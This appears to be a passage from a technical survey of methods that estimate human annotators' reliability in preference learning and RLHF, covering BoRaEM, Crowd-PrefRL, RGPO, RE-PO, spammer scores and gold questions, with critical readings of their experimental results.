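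The difficulty is that two unknowns, β and the score difference, are multiplied together inside a logistic curve. BoRaEM gets rid of the curve with a mathematical identity based on the Pólya–Gamma distribution. For one comparison, let η = β × (winner's score − loser's score). Then

σ(η) = ½ × exp(η/2) × ∫ exp(−ωη²/2) p(ω) dω,

where ω is an extra hidden number and p(ω) is its Pólya–Gamma distribution. In words, the logistic curve is a weighted sum of bell-shaped curves, one for each value of ω. If we knew ω, the log-probability of the answer would be η/2 − ωη²/2 plus a constant. That is a parabola, whose peak is easy to find.

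The E-step replaces ω with its expected value under the current estimates:

κ = tanh(η/2) / (2η), or ¼ when η = 0.

The M-step then alternates between two calculations. With the scores fixed, each worker's coefficient is

β = (sum of d) / (2 × sum of κd²),

where d is the winner's score minus the loser's in each of that worker's comparisons. With the coefficients fixed, the scores are the solution of a set of linear equations in which each comparison has the weight β²κ. A worker at β = 0 therefore has no influence, and one at −0.8 has as much influence as one at 0.8, but in the opposite direction.

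Suppose a worker judges four pairs, each with a score difference of two points, and chooses the higher-scored item three times. The values of d are 2, 2, 2 and −2, which sum to 4. With β starting at 0.8, κ is 0.21 for every pair and the formula gives a new β of 0.60. If the scores stay fixed, further rounds lower β to 0.55, where the model predicts 75% correct answers on such pairs.

Shejole and colleagues also put a prior on β, centred on zero. With their default setting, this worker would get about 0.42 instead of 0.55. This prior moves workers with short records towards being ignored, whereas the Beta(6, 4) prior described earlier gives newcomers modest trust. After each round, BoRaEM rescales the scores to a standard size and adjusts the coefficients to match, because the scale would otherwise be ambiguous.

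### What the convergence proof covers

Shejole and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, every local optimum of BoRaEM's M-step is close to the global one. The M-step's alternating calculations might otherwise settle on a poor solution. The proof uses a table with a row for each worker and a column for each item, in which each entry is the worker's coefficient multiplied by the item's score. The distance between a local optimum and the global one depends on how well such a table can fit the M-step's target values.

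The conditions are far from ordinary use:

- All scores lie between −0.1 and 0.1. Even a worker with β = 1 would then choose the best item over the worst only 55% of the time.
- No worker's comparisons form a cycle, such as A with B, B with C and C with A.
- Workers and items are drawn uniformly at random, and the number of comparisons is a large multiple of the number of workers times the number of items.

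With the constants in the proof, the theorem would require millions of comparisons for each combination of a worker and an item, but the largest data set in the paper has only one for every 150 combinations. The last two conditions also conflict, because a worker who avoids cycles among n items can judge at most n − 1 different pairs. Workers who never repeat a pair therefore supply fewer than one comparison per combination. The theorem helps to explain why the alternating updates can work, but the case for using BoRaEM depends on its experimental results.

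### Results with real workers

Shejole and colleagues tested the method on two datasets of human comparisons. In FaceAge, 4,091 workers made 250,249 judgements about which of two people looked older, and the correct ranking came from the people's real ages. In Passage, 624 workers made 11,763 judgements about which of two texts was harder to read, and the correct ranking came from standard reading levels. The table includes a version of the scaled model that Jin, Xu and colleagues fitted by gradient descent in 2020. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance.

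| Method | FaceAge: pairs in right order | FaceAge: tau | Passage: pairs in right order | Passage: tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 79.01% | 0.5754 | 68.04% | 0.3407 |
| Crowd-BT (error channel) | 79.17% | 0.5787 | 70.02% | 0.3779 |
| Scaled, gradient descent | 79.20% | 0.5793 | 69.53% | 0.3688 |
| BoRaEM (scaled) | 79.21% | 0.5795 | 69.59% | 0.3698 |

On FaceAge, BoRaEM came first, but it put only two more pairs per thousand in the right order than plain Bradley–Terry. It had a clearer advantage in speed over the other methods that estimate reliability, taking under seven seconds while gradient descent took 83 and Crowd-BT took 138. Plain Bradley–Terry took less than one second.

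Reliability estimation had little room to improve results on FaceAge because the people who collected the data had already removed workers who failed test questions. Kendall's tau also measures only the order of the items, which can stay largely correct even when many answers are random, as the cup example shows. A reward model might benefit more because an agent also depends on the distances between scores.

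The gain was larger on Passage, at 1.6 percentage points for BoRaEM and 2.0 for Crowd-BT. Crowd-BT may have done better there because of how FaceAge was filtered. FaceAge's test questions showed people with large age gaps, so they caught workers who made mistakes on easy pairs, which are the mistakes the error channel describes. The Passage data, which come from the paper that introduced Crowd-BT, have no recorded filtering of this kind. But the margins are small, and two data sets are too few to confirm the explanation.

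### Adding spammers

The benefit of estimating reliability became clear when Shejole and colleagues added simulated spammers to the real workers. Three tests each used one type of spammer, who either chose at random, favoured one side of the screen, or gave reversed answers. A fourth test mixed the three types in equal numbers. Spammers made as many comparisons on average as real workers, and they made up at most 44% of the workforce.

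On FaceAge, the rankings from plain Bradley–Terry got much worse as spammers joined. BoRaEM and the other scaled methods held up best, followed by Crowd-BT. Estimating reliability therefore prevented serious damage to the rankings when newcomers were unscreened, though it gained almost nothing with workers who had already been screened. However, the original workers always outnumbered the spammers, who behaved in simple, consistent ways.

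Estimating reliability can also make rankings worse. In simulations with 500 workers and no adversaries, plain Bradley–Terry gave better rankings than the reliability methods when there were few comparisons. The smallest test had 2,000 comparisons, or four per worker, which is too few to tell an unlucky worker from a bad one.

In another simulation, Shejole and colleagues drew the coefficients evenly from −1 to 1, so about half of the workers opposed the true order. They report that BoRaEM's performance remained high, and that its performance on FaceAge was identical whether every worker started at β or at −β. But under BoRaEM's update rules, changing the sign of the starting value reverses the final ranking, and an evenly divided workforce doesn't reliably indicate which direction is right. Both results make sense if the evaluation corrected the direction of the ranking before scoring it.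 Anyone who uses the method on an evenly divided workforce would need another way to determine the direction, such as a few items whose order is known.

### From ranked items to a trained agent

BoRaEM gives one score to each item in a fixed list. An agent keeps producing new behaviour, so it needs a reward model that can score clips outside that list. One solution is to combine the trainers' answers first, then train the reward model on the combined answers as if they came from one person.

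Crowd-PrefRL, by Chhan and colleagues, repeats three steps. First, a crowd compares pairs of clips, and the spectral meta-learner described earlier combines the answers into one label per pair. Next, the system fits an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model to the labels. Finally, the agent trains on the reward model's scores and produces new clips for the next round. The system asks the crowd about pairs on which several versions of the reward model disagree.

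The crowds were simulated, and the users in them made both kinds of mistake described above. Each user had a β between 0.1 and 10, which caused mistakes on close pairs, and up to a 20% chance of an accidental error on any pair. The spectral meta-learner uses only the pattern of agreement between users, so it doesn't assume either model of error.

The spectral labels usually beat the majority vote by a few points at most, but they had fewer errors than the best individual in nearly every crowd. Much of their advantage over the best individual probably comes just from pooling several users' answers. If seven users each make independent errors on 28% of pairs, their majority is wrong on only about 10%, while the best users in these crowds were wrong on about 15%.

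Chhan and colleagues then trained agents on three simulated robots (a two-legged walker, a four-legged walker and a running cheetah) using labels from two crowds of 15. They chose the first crowd because its spectral labels were about four points more accurate than its majority vote, and the second because the two methods were about equally accurate. With the first crowd, agents trained on spectral labels collected more reward on all three robots than agents trained on majority-vote labels, and on the two walkers they came close to agents trained on perfect labels. With the second crowd, the difference in reward between the two methods was small.

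This is evidence that a few points of label accuracy can affect an agent's performance. Chhan and colleagues suggest that the benefit compounds, because a better reward model early on leads to better behaviour for the crowd to judge later. But a four-point gap is near the top of the range they found, so a typical crowd would gain less. They compared the best individual's labels with the crowd's, but did not train an agent on that individual's labels.

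Every user judges every pair, so 1,500 answers from a crowd of 15 cover only 100 pairs. The same number of answers could cover 1,500 pairs if each were judged once. Chhan and colleagues leave sparse feedback to future work, so their experiments do not show whether repeated judgments of fewer pairs or single judgments of more pairs would train a better agent.

### When part of the crowd wants something else

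Crowd-PrefRL can also detect a group of users with a different goal. Chhan and colleagues simulated a one-legged hopping robot and 15 users. Eleven of the users preferred clips in which the robot moved forward faster, and four preferred clips in which it jumped higher. They first trained the robot on the average of the two goals, then had the users compare 100 pairs of its attempts.

After 25,000 training steps, the spectral weights fell into two groups, with the four trainers who favored high jumps on one side of zero and the majority on the other, so a minority vote for a high jump counted against that jump in the combined label. After 100,000 steps, the weights no longer separated the two groups. The robot had learned both to go far and to jump high, so attempts that went further also tended to go higher, and both groups preferred the same clips.

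The researchers repeated the test with 150 users, 40 of them in the minority, and a standard clustering method that chose the number of groups itself. The method found two groups at 25,000 steps and one at 100,000. When the researchers combined the answers within each group found at 25,000 steps, the labels matched that group's goal with about 1% errors for the minority and none for the majority.

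A system could learn a separate reward for each such group, whereas the plain spectral label would reverse the minority's wishes. But the later result shows that finding a single group does not prove that everyone has the same goal, because people with different goals disagree only about clips that force a choice between those goals.

### Learning the reward and the trainers' expertise together

Another method is to put β or q directly into the reward model's training instead of combining labels first. Each comparison then needs only one answer. Because all trainers' answers shape the same reward model, the system can compare trainers who never judged the same pair.

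Hosseini and colleagues compared their system, which uses the scaled model and allows negative coefficients, with an error-channel version on a simulated walker. Two of the five simulated trainers were reliable, two were random and one was reversed. The scaled version levelled off at a reward of about 950. The error-channel version learned more slowly, reached about 850 and fell to roughly 700 near the end.

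Both models can describe these five trainers exactly, so this result does not show that the scaled model describes trainers better. The difference must come from how training proceeds, and the scaled version also had several stabilising adjustments. Without one of these adjustments, it levelled off at about 550, well below the error-channel version. The adjustments therefore mattered at least as much as the choice of model.

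Both versions give each trainer a single number, although people usually know more about some things than others. In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) point out that an answer's reliability depends on who gave it and how much that person knows about the relevant part of the task. A nurse may be a good judge of how a robot lifts a patient but a poor judge of how much electricity it uses. Hosseini and colleagues note that in Daniels-Koch and Freedman's tests, the system was given each simulated teacher's areas of expertise and did not have to learn them.

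Differences in expertise also affect whom to ask. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2026) models teachers who differ in rationality, expertise and cost, and presents algorithms that choose when to ask for feedback and which teacher to ask. Active selection outperformed the baselines on tasks based on recommending papers and testing COVID-19 vaccines. The most accurate teacher is not always the most informative. In the Bradley–Terry model, the size of a score difference is estimated from how often people choose the worse option, so a teacher who never makes mistakes shows which option is better but not by how much.

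*Improving Reward Learning by Estimating Annotator Expertise* (Czempin, Freedman and colleagues, 2025) estimates expertise from the comparisons themselves. As Hosseini and colleagues describe it, the system learns a neural reward model from a fixed set of comparisons and multiplies each score difference by a coefficient β(s), which depends on both the annotator and the situation s. One person's comparisons can therefore count heavily on one subject and hardly at all on another. During training, the system saves several versions of the model and uses a small set of trusted comparisons to choose among them.

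A system would need a coefficient that depends on the situation to deal with Sara, who is reliable until the robot puts the glasses at risk. In the main version of the method, however, β(s) cannot fall below zero, because Czempin and colleagues assume that no annotator is adversarial. At best, the system could learn to ignore Sara's answers about the glasses, and only if it had enough comparisons involving glasses to detect the change.

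## Does weighting annotators by reliability improve language models?

Language models learn from the same kind of comparison as the simulated robots, except that the two options are written responses to a prompt. A dataset may contain judgements from hundreds of annotators. The methods described so far could estimate each annotator's reliability, but most language-model training discards the record of who gave which answer.

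### What happens to the annotator's name

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), from 2023, trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It gives each response an implicit score,

score = b × log(probability under the model in training / probability under a frozen copy of the original model),

where b is a constant, and puts the difference between two scores into the Bradley–Terry formula. Training then makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one. Two variants appear in the experiments below. IPO aims for a fixed gap between the responses instead of an ever larger one, and SimPO drops the frozen copy and corrects for the length of each response.

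All three methods need only a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. When several annotators judge the same pair, the usual practice is to reduce their votes to one winner beforehand, and the formula doesn't include the annotators' identities. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* points out that the resulting score mixes the quality of the response with the annotator's psychology and culture and the interface they used.

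According to *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025), Anthropic and NVIDIA report that their annotators are consistent only 60% to 70% of the time. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 20% to 40% of the pairs in modern preference datasets may be corrupted or inconsistent.

### How RGPO weights people and comparisons

Huang and colleagues developed Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO) for datasets in which several annotators judge each pair. RGPO first converts every judgement into a vote for response A, response B or a tie. It then uses Dawid–Skene EM to estimate a three-by-three confusion matrix for each annotator and the probability that each comparison's latent answer is A, B or a tie.

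An annotator's reliability score, q, is the average of the three correct-answer probabilities in their matrix. Someone who votes at random scores 0.33. Someone who always picks the better response but never recognises a tie scores only 0.67, because the average counts ties as much as each of the other two answers. Someone who recognises every tie but always reverses A and B also scores 0.33, although their votes are far more informative than random ones.

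RGPO takes the most probable latent answer as the label for each comparison and removes the comparisons whose most probable answer is a tie. It then decides how much each remaining comparison should count in training. Among the annotators who chose A or B, let P be the share of the total reliability that belongs to those who chose A. The agreement score and the loss weight are

s = 1 + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂(1 − P), and weight = ½ × (tanh(s/λ) + 1).

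The agreement score s is 1 when all annotators agree and 0 when the reliability is evenly divided. The constant λ, normally 1, controls how much the weight depends on s.

Suppose four annotators have reliability scores of 0.7, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. If only the least reliable one chooses B, then P = 2.0/2.5 = 0.8 and the weight is 0.64. If only one of the two most reliable chooses B, P is 0.72 and the weight is 0.57. With equal reliabilities, any 3-to-1 vote would have a weight of 0.59. The weight therefore depends mainly on how the votes split and only slightly on who voted which way.

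This formula gives a unanimous vote a weight of 0.88 and an even split 0.50, so an evenly split comparison still counts more than half as much as a unanimous one. Huang and colleagues also mention normalising the weights to between 0 and 1, which may widen the gap.

The reliability score also has no sign, so the loss weight counts a reversed annotator's vote for A as support for A, even though EM can use the same vote as evidence for B when it infers the label.

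### Small gains over DPO and large ones over SimPO

Huang and colleagues trained two open models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on two datasets. MultiPref has 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators, including domain experts, with four judgements per comparison. The part of HelpSteer2 that records disagreement has 11,824 comparisons, with up to six judgements each. They used only the helpfulness judgements from each dataset.

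The results come from two automatic tests in which a language model judges the answers. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions and measures how often the trained model's answer beats one from an older version of GPT-4. It gives a raw win rate and a length-controlled one, which corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. Arena-Hard does much the same with 500 difficult queries.

Each training method has twelve results, from two models, two datasets and three scores. The table summarises how these results changed when Huang and colleagues added RGPO to a version trained on unweighted votes.

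| Method | Average change, MultiPref | Average change, HelpSteer2 | Statistically significant gains | Results that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +1.4 points | +1.5 points | 4 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| IPO | +0.8 points | +0.9 points | 1 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| SimPO | +5.1 points | +11.5 points | 10 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

RGPO usually helps, but the gains over DPO and IPO are small. Four results got worse, all for Qwen, by 0.4 to 1.1 points.

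The large gains came with SimPO, whose training was unstable. On HelpSteer2, plain SimPO cut Llama's Arena-Hard score from 36.9% before training to 6.1%. RGPO raised it to 26.1%, still below the untrained model's score. Its raw AlpacaEval score was also lower than the untrained model's (25.6% against 31.6%), although its length-controlled score was ten points higher.

Even DPO training on HelpSteer2 left Llama slightly worse on all three scores than it was before. RGPO raised only the length-controlled score above its starting point. For this model and dataset, much of RGPO's benefit was in avoiding damage from the training.

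### Where the gain comes from

Huang and colleagues removed parts of RGPO one at a time, using Llama and MultiPref. They also tried removing the 1,712 of 41,844 annotations (about 4%) that annotators had marked as guesses or said they weren't confident about.

| Training method | AlpacaEval, raw | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 39.5% | 35.6% | 43.7% |
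| DPO without low-confidence answers | 38.7% | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| Loss weights without reliability estimation | 39.0% | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Reliability estimation without loss weights | 40.1% | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Full RGPO | 40.7% | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Most of the gain comes from the EM step, which replaces the majority's labels and decides which comparisons are ties. The loss weights add about one point when used with the EM step and nothing on their own. Dropping the answers that annotators themselves doubted produced about half of the Arena-Hard gain, though it slightly lowered the raw AlpacaEval score.

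The researchers also tried six values of the constant λ in the loss weight, from 0.5 to 3. The length-controlled score ranged from 36.1% to 39.1% without a clear trend, and the paper lists only one random seed. All six values beat plain DPO on that score and on Arena-Hard, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The best AlpacaEval scores came from λ = 3, where the formula gives almost the same weight to every comparison. When the researchers used s itself as the weight, so evenly split votes had no effect, the AlpacaEval results were no better than plain DPO's. That setting also weakens training overall, which may explain the result.

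The EM step removes many more comparisons than the plain vote does. RGPO treated 29.0% of MultiPref comparisons as ties, against 12.3% for the plain vote. On HelpSteer2 the shares were 31.9% and 11.7%. Huang and colleagues conclude that RGPO identifies ambiguous comparisons for which a plain vote still picks a winner.

But the model infers ties without independent evidence that the two responses are equally good. EM separates comparisons into three groups by their voting patterns, and a group in which people often contradict each other can be labelled "tie". Some of the removed comparisons may have a clear answer that annotators found hard to recognise. Those comparisons might be more useful for training a language model than the easy ones. Huang and colleagues also suggest that q accounts for the difficulty of each annotator's comparisons, but the confusion matrix has no term for difficulty.

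On MultiPref, the extra ties shrank the training set by 19%, from 9,177 comparisons to 7,424, and training time per pass through the data also fell by 19%. The smaller dataset is enough to explain the faster training, which Huang and colleagues attribute to cleaner data and better weighting. RGPO's models also received fewer updates than the models they were compared with. That alone could help when training makes a model worse, as it did with SimPO. A fairer control would remove the same number of comparisons by a simpler rule, such as dropping those with the narrowest votes, without estimating anybody's reliability.

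### HelpSteer2 has no annotator identities

RGPO did just as well on HelpSteer2, a dataset that doesn't identify its annotators, and this is the strongest reason to doubt that RGPO benefits from knowing whom to trust. HelpSteer2 only lists the judgements of each comparison in order, so Huang and colleagues treated each position in the list as a person. "Annotator 0" is whoever comes first, which may be somebody different on the next comparison.

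The six positions received reliability scores between 0.48 and 0.70. Huang and colleagues argue that the positions capture real differences in behaviour, because the first three tend to contain higher ratings and the fourth and fifth tend to contain larger gaps between the two responses. But those patterns could reflect how the data were collected or sorted. In the paper's examples, one comparison has six judgements and another has five, so the last position is sometimes empty. If the developers requested extra judgements only for difficult comparisons, the later positions would look less reliable regardless of who filled them.

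RGPO's average gain over DPO was 1.5 points with these stand-ins and 1.4 points with MultiPref's real identities. Huang and colleagues interpret the HelpSteer2 results as showing that the method can also work on datasets without annotator identities. The results also suggest that much of the benefit comes from removing contested comparisons, which requires no knowledge of the annotators. Shuffling the identities within MultiPref and retraining would test this directly, because any gain that remained could not depend on the reliability of individual people.

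MultiPref could support another check because only some of its annotators are domain experts, but Huang and colleagues do not report whether the experts received higher scores. The scores averaged 0.65, and most were between 0.5 and 0.8. The lowest scores went mainly to annotators who had labelled very few comparisons.

### RE-PO: weighting a single label

RGPO needs several votes on each comparison because it checks annotators against each other. RE-PO, by Cao and colleagues, checks each annotator against the language model being trained, so it needs only one vote per comparison. RE-PO uses the error-channel model from the previous section, with η as the annotator's reliability.

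Let p be the probability that the language model currently gives to the annotator's choice. The probability that the label is correct is then

w = pη / [pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)].

This is Bayes' rule, with the language model's preference counted as a second vote. Training uses w as a soft label, moving p towards w rather than treating the annotator's choice as certain. RE-PO then moves each annotator's η towards the average w of their labels in the current batch. Cao and colleagues start every η at 0.9 and move it 10% of the way with each batch.

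The table shows w for two annotators. The value in brackets is w − p, which measures how strongly the label pushes the model towards the annotator's choice.

| Model's probability for the annotator's choice | Push under ordinary DPO | η = 0.9 | η = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.99 (0.04) | 0.97 (0.02) |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 (0.40) | 0.60 (0.10) |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.32 (0.27) | 0.07 (0.02) |

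When the model favors neither response, w equals the annotator's reliability. When the model strongly favors the response the annotator rejected, even the better annotator's label is more likely wrong than right. Ordinary DPO would make its largest updates in this case.

Cao and colleagues write that a label with a low w reverses training, pushing the model towards the response the annotator rejected. Under their formulas, this happens only if η is below 0.5. At any higher η, w is larger than p, so the label still pushes the model towards the annotator's choice, but more weakly.

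RE-PO gave almost no weight to one label from a task that asked only for a category number. The preferred response gave the correct number, then rambled through a series of invented problems, some with wrong answers. The rejected response gave the correct number and a short explanation. RE-PO estimated a 0.04 probability that the label was correct. Weighting annotators alone could not single out a mistake like this, because an annotator's weight applies to all their labels.

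But the check can fail when the language model has a mistaken preference. Honest labels that contradict that preference get a low w, so they have little effect on training. The estimated reliability of the annotators who gave those labels then falls, which reduces the influence of their other labels too. The same self-confirming process occurs in MTIRL, where early verdicts play the role of the model's preference.

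The paper's convergence theorem does not rule this out, because it assumes that half of the circular problem is already solved. It proves that η converges to the annotator's true reliability if the language model already matches the true preferences. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that RE-PO might fail if it started from a badly misaligned model. They did not see this in their experiments, but all of those began with models that had already learned to follow instructions.

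They also tested the estimates on a small model, using GPT-4o's labels as the correct answers and adding random errors to copies of the data. The estimated reliabilities stayed close to the true ones, even when only one of two annotators became less reliable. Because the errors were random, the experiment did not cover annotators who share a misconception with the model.

### Larger gains without weighting people

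RE-PO's main experiments did not weight individual annotators, because the datasets did not identify them. Cao and colleagues instead assigned every label to one "virtual" annotator with a single η, so only w could vary between labels. They trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B with DPO, IPO, SimPO and CPO.

RE-PO improved all 16 AlpacaEval results, by between 1.3 and 7.0 points and by 3.4 on average. With DPO, the length-controlled score rose from 28.5% to 35.5% for Mistral and from 40.8% to 44.1% for Llama. Label smoothing, a simpler method that makes every label less certain by the same small amount, beat RE-PO on three of the 16 results but was usually worse. Robust DPO, which corrects for one fixed error rate, scored below plain DPO on Llama. Estimating which labels are unreliable therefore seems to work better than treating them all as equally doubtful.

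The seven-point gain depended on the settings. With starting reliabilities of 0.55, 0.75 or 0.99 instead of 0.9, Mistral's length-controlled gain over DPO was between 2.4 and 2.9 points. Updating η much more slowly also reduced that gain and left the raw win rate slightly below plain DPO's.

Cao and colleagues gave each annotator a separate η only on the MultiPref dataset, and Huang and colleagues also trained Llama on that dataset. The two groups got similar results from plain DPO, so their results can be roughly compared.

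| Llama-3-8B trained on MultiPref | AlpacaEval, raw | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, run by Huang and colleagues | 39.5% | 35.6% |
| DPO with RGPO | 40.7% | 38.3% |
| DPO, run by Cao and colleagues | 39.3% | 36.7% |
| DPO with RE-PO | 44.4% | 41.1% |

RE-PO's gains were larger, at 5.1 and 4.4 points. For Mistral they were 2.4 and 3.0 points. The training set-ups differed, so the table doesn't prove that RE-PO is the better method. It also doesn't show how much the 227 personal reliabilities contributed, because Cao and colleagues did not report a MultiPref run with one η shared by all annotators. The gains were about the same size as those with the virtual annotator, so the label weights may account for most of the improvement.

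The two methods also score the same annotators very differently. RGPO's scores centre on 0.65, whereas RE-PO places most people close to 1, with a tail of less trusted ones. Part of the difference is the scale, since RGPO counts ties and RE-PO does not. The rest may arise because RGPO compares annotators with one another, while RE-PO compares them with a language model that is learning from their answers and so comes to agree with them. Without verified answers, neither set of scores can be read as the share of judgements that a person gets right.

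### When the question makes the label unreliable

A careful annotator may still not know enough to judge a particular answer, such as one about the correct dose of a drug. If most annotators don't know enough either, they may agree on the wrong answer, and RGPO would treat their agreement as a sign of quality.

*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* models what annotators know and how well they can judge. It adjusts the Bradley–Terry model according to how closely an annotator's answer is likely to match what they would really prefer, so answers the annotator could not check have less influence on the scores. In a test where annotators were likely to be unreliable, the resulting preference models gave more weight to qualities such as factual accuracy than existing methods did.

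Reliability-Aware Preference Learning (RAPL), which Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan proposed in 2025, also works on single judgements. According to Hosseini and colleagues, it estimates how reliable each one is and weights the reward model's training accordingly. These weights could in principle identify difficult questions even when all annotators are equally competent, whereas weighting by annotator would give everyone the same weight.

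### Automatic judges and commercial practice

With both RGPO and RE-PO, a language model judge preferred the trained model's answers more often, but the evaluations did not measure whether people preferred them. Cao and colleagues repeated the MultiPref evaluation with a different judge, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, and RE-PO again beat plain DPO. This makes it less likely that the gain depends on one judge's preferences, but different language models can favor the same style.

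In one RGPO experiment, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with SimPO and RGPO on MultiPref beat the older GPT-4's answers 85% of the time, up from 43% before training. A few thousand comparisons are unlikely to have made the model that much more helpful, so it probably also learned a style that the judge favors.

These experiments used public data and fairly small open models, so they don't show whether commercial developers weight their annotators. The screening test that OpenAI used for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* was a coarse kind of weighting that gave no weight to people who failed and equal weight to everyone who passed. A developer that pays its own annotators would normally have the annotator identities that HelpSteer2 lacks, and could compare using a separate weight for each annotator with using one shared weight on the same data.

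## How are careless trainers detected, and what is done with their feedback?

A developer who knows which person gave each answer can look for people who aren't judging the items. Some careless trainers click at random. Others always give the same answer, as Carla does, or always choose the option on the left. Some start carefully and then rush, and some paste the question into a chatbot and copy its answer.

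Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, studied two datasets that still contained answers from people who had failed quality checks. They were 19 of the 123 annotators (15%) who rated AI conversations for harmful language, and 40 of the 207 workers (19%) who answered a survey about crowd work. Most of them answered in patterns like everyone else's. Those who stood out gave nearly the same answer every time, whereas many detection methods look for random answers.

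If the system shuffles the sides and records only which text won, a trainer's habit of picking the left-hand text looks like random choice. FactorBT, a 2019 model that Shejole and colleagues describe, therefore assumes that a trainer sometimes judges the pair in the ordinary Bradley–Terry way and otherwise follows irrelevant features such as position on the screen. Suppose a trainer judges 70% of pairs and picks the left-hand text for the rest. If the right-hand text is two points better, this trainer picks the left one 38% of the time, compared with 12% for someone who judges every pair.

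### Why accuracy can mislead

If the cup-clearing robot improves until 90% of its moves are right, Carla is correct 90% of the time without looking. A careful trainer who recognises 85% of the good moves and 85% of the bad ones is correct only 85% of the time, so Carla scores higher on accuracy.

Raykar and Yu (2012), in *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, proposed a spammer score that avoids this problem. It uses two numbers from the trainer's confusion matrix. Sensitivity is the probability that the trainer says "right" about a good move, and specificity is the probability that the trainer says "wrong" about a bad one. Someone who ignores the moves must be equally likely to say "right" about good and bad ones, so

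sensitivity = 1 − specificity, or sensitivity + specificity − 1 = 0.

This holds whether the person always says "right", never says it or tosses a coin. The spammer score is the square of the left-hand side:

S = (sensitivity + specificity − 1)².

A score near 0 means that the answers carry no information, and a score of 1 means that they identify the correct answer perfectly. The careful trainer scores (0.85 + 0.85 − 1)², or 0.49, and Carla scores (1 + 0 − 1)², or 0. The share of good moves doesn't affect either score. For the six moves in the original example, the scores are:

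| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Sum minus 1 | Spammer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ned | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| Carla | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ivo | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Sara | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.44 |

Ivo scores as high as Ruth because squaring removes the minus sign. Raykar and Yu intended this, since EM can reverse Ivo's answers and use them. Ned tried to answer correctly but scores zero, the same as Carla, so you cannot tell from a low score whether a trainer was careless or unskilled. Six moves are also too few to judge anyone.

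With more than two possible answers, a spammer's confusion matrix has identical rows, and the score measures how much the rows differ. An annotator who recognises every tie but always reverses A and B scores 1, while one who votes at random scores 0. RGPO's reliability score, described in the previous section, was 0.33 for both.

When nobody knows the correct answers, the system has to use EM's estimates of sensitivity and specificity, which are poor when one answer is rare. If only ten of 100 moves are bad, the estimated specificity of a trainer who recognises 80% of bad moves has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, even if the system knows which moves are bad. In Raykar and Yu's simulations, majority voting seemed to do better than EM when one answer was rare.

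Subramanian, Rosales and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating Crowdsourcing Participants in the Absence of Ground-Truth*, instead measured how hard it was to predict each person's labels from everybody else's. Simulated annotators who were wrong half the time scored worst. But this test may not detect someone like Carla, because a constant answer is the easiest to predict.

### Gold questions

A gold question is an item whose correct answer is already known. Because it doesn't depend on the other trainers, it works even when most of the crowd is careless or hostile. But a short test makes mistakes in both directions, as these figures for yes-or-no questions show:

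| Pass mark | Random clicker passes | Trainer with C = 0.9 fails | Trainer with C = 0.7 fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 out of 10 | 5.5% | 7.0% | 62% |
| 15 out of 20 | 2.1% | 1.1% | 58% |

If 15 of 100 applicants click at random and the other 85 have C = 0.9, the ten-question test excludes about 14 of the random clickers and six of the good trainers. It would also reject most applicants with C = 0.7, whose answers would still be useful in a weighted vote.

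The choice of questions matters as much as their number. If the developer draws ten gold questions at random from moves that are 90% good, Carla has a 93% chance of getting at least eight right. If half the questions show bad moves, she scores exactly five, so she always fails.

Preference comparisons are harder to test because people may legitimately prefer different texts (*How Humans Help LLMs*, 2025). Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that gold questions should have clear answers and look like ordinary items. They suggest selecting the pairs that an existing reward model ranks with the highest confidence, then having experts check them. On most of the six datasets they examined, the reward model agreed with human annotators on more than 90% of the pairs in the top tenth by confidence.

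They then tested 90 annotators on the crowdsourcing platform Prolific. Some received these realistic gold questions, and others received obvious checks such as "Please select the first option". The gold questions were better at separating accurate annotators from inaccurate ones. But very clear pairs are also easy to judge, so they reveal careless clicking more readily than an inability to see small differences.

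Annotators may also adjust their effort to the test. Liu and colleagues show that annotators who want a bonus for the least effort will work just hard enough to stay near the pass mark, where results remain uncertain. The variance of the result then shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of gold questions. Going from 25 questions to 100 reduces it by a factor of about 2.4. If effort stayed fixed, the uncertainty about who passes would shrink exponentially with n. Liu and colleagues recommend between a few tens and a hundred questions.

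Every gold question costs money without producing a new label. *Pushing the Boundaries of Crowd-enabled Databases with Query-driven Schema Expansion* (2012) followed the usual advice at the time and added 100 gold questions to 1,000 films to be classified. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb from estimation tasks that sets the number of gold questions at the square root of the number of labels a worker provides, which is ten for 100 labels but only 50 for 2,500.

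Reusing a small set of gold questions (questions with known answers) is cheaper than making new ones, but workers can recognise them and warn each other, because the same gold questions keep coming back while each ordinary item goes to only a few workers. Generating gold questions by program makes them cheaper to replace.

### Removing people or reducing their weight

Once a system flags a trainer as possibly careless, it can remove that person, give all their answers less weight, or weight each answer separately. The harm from a mistaken flag differs between these options.

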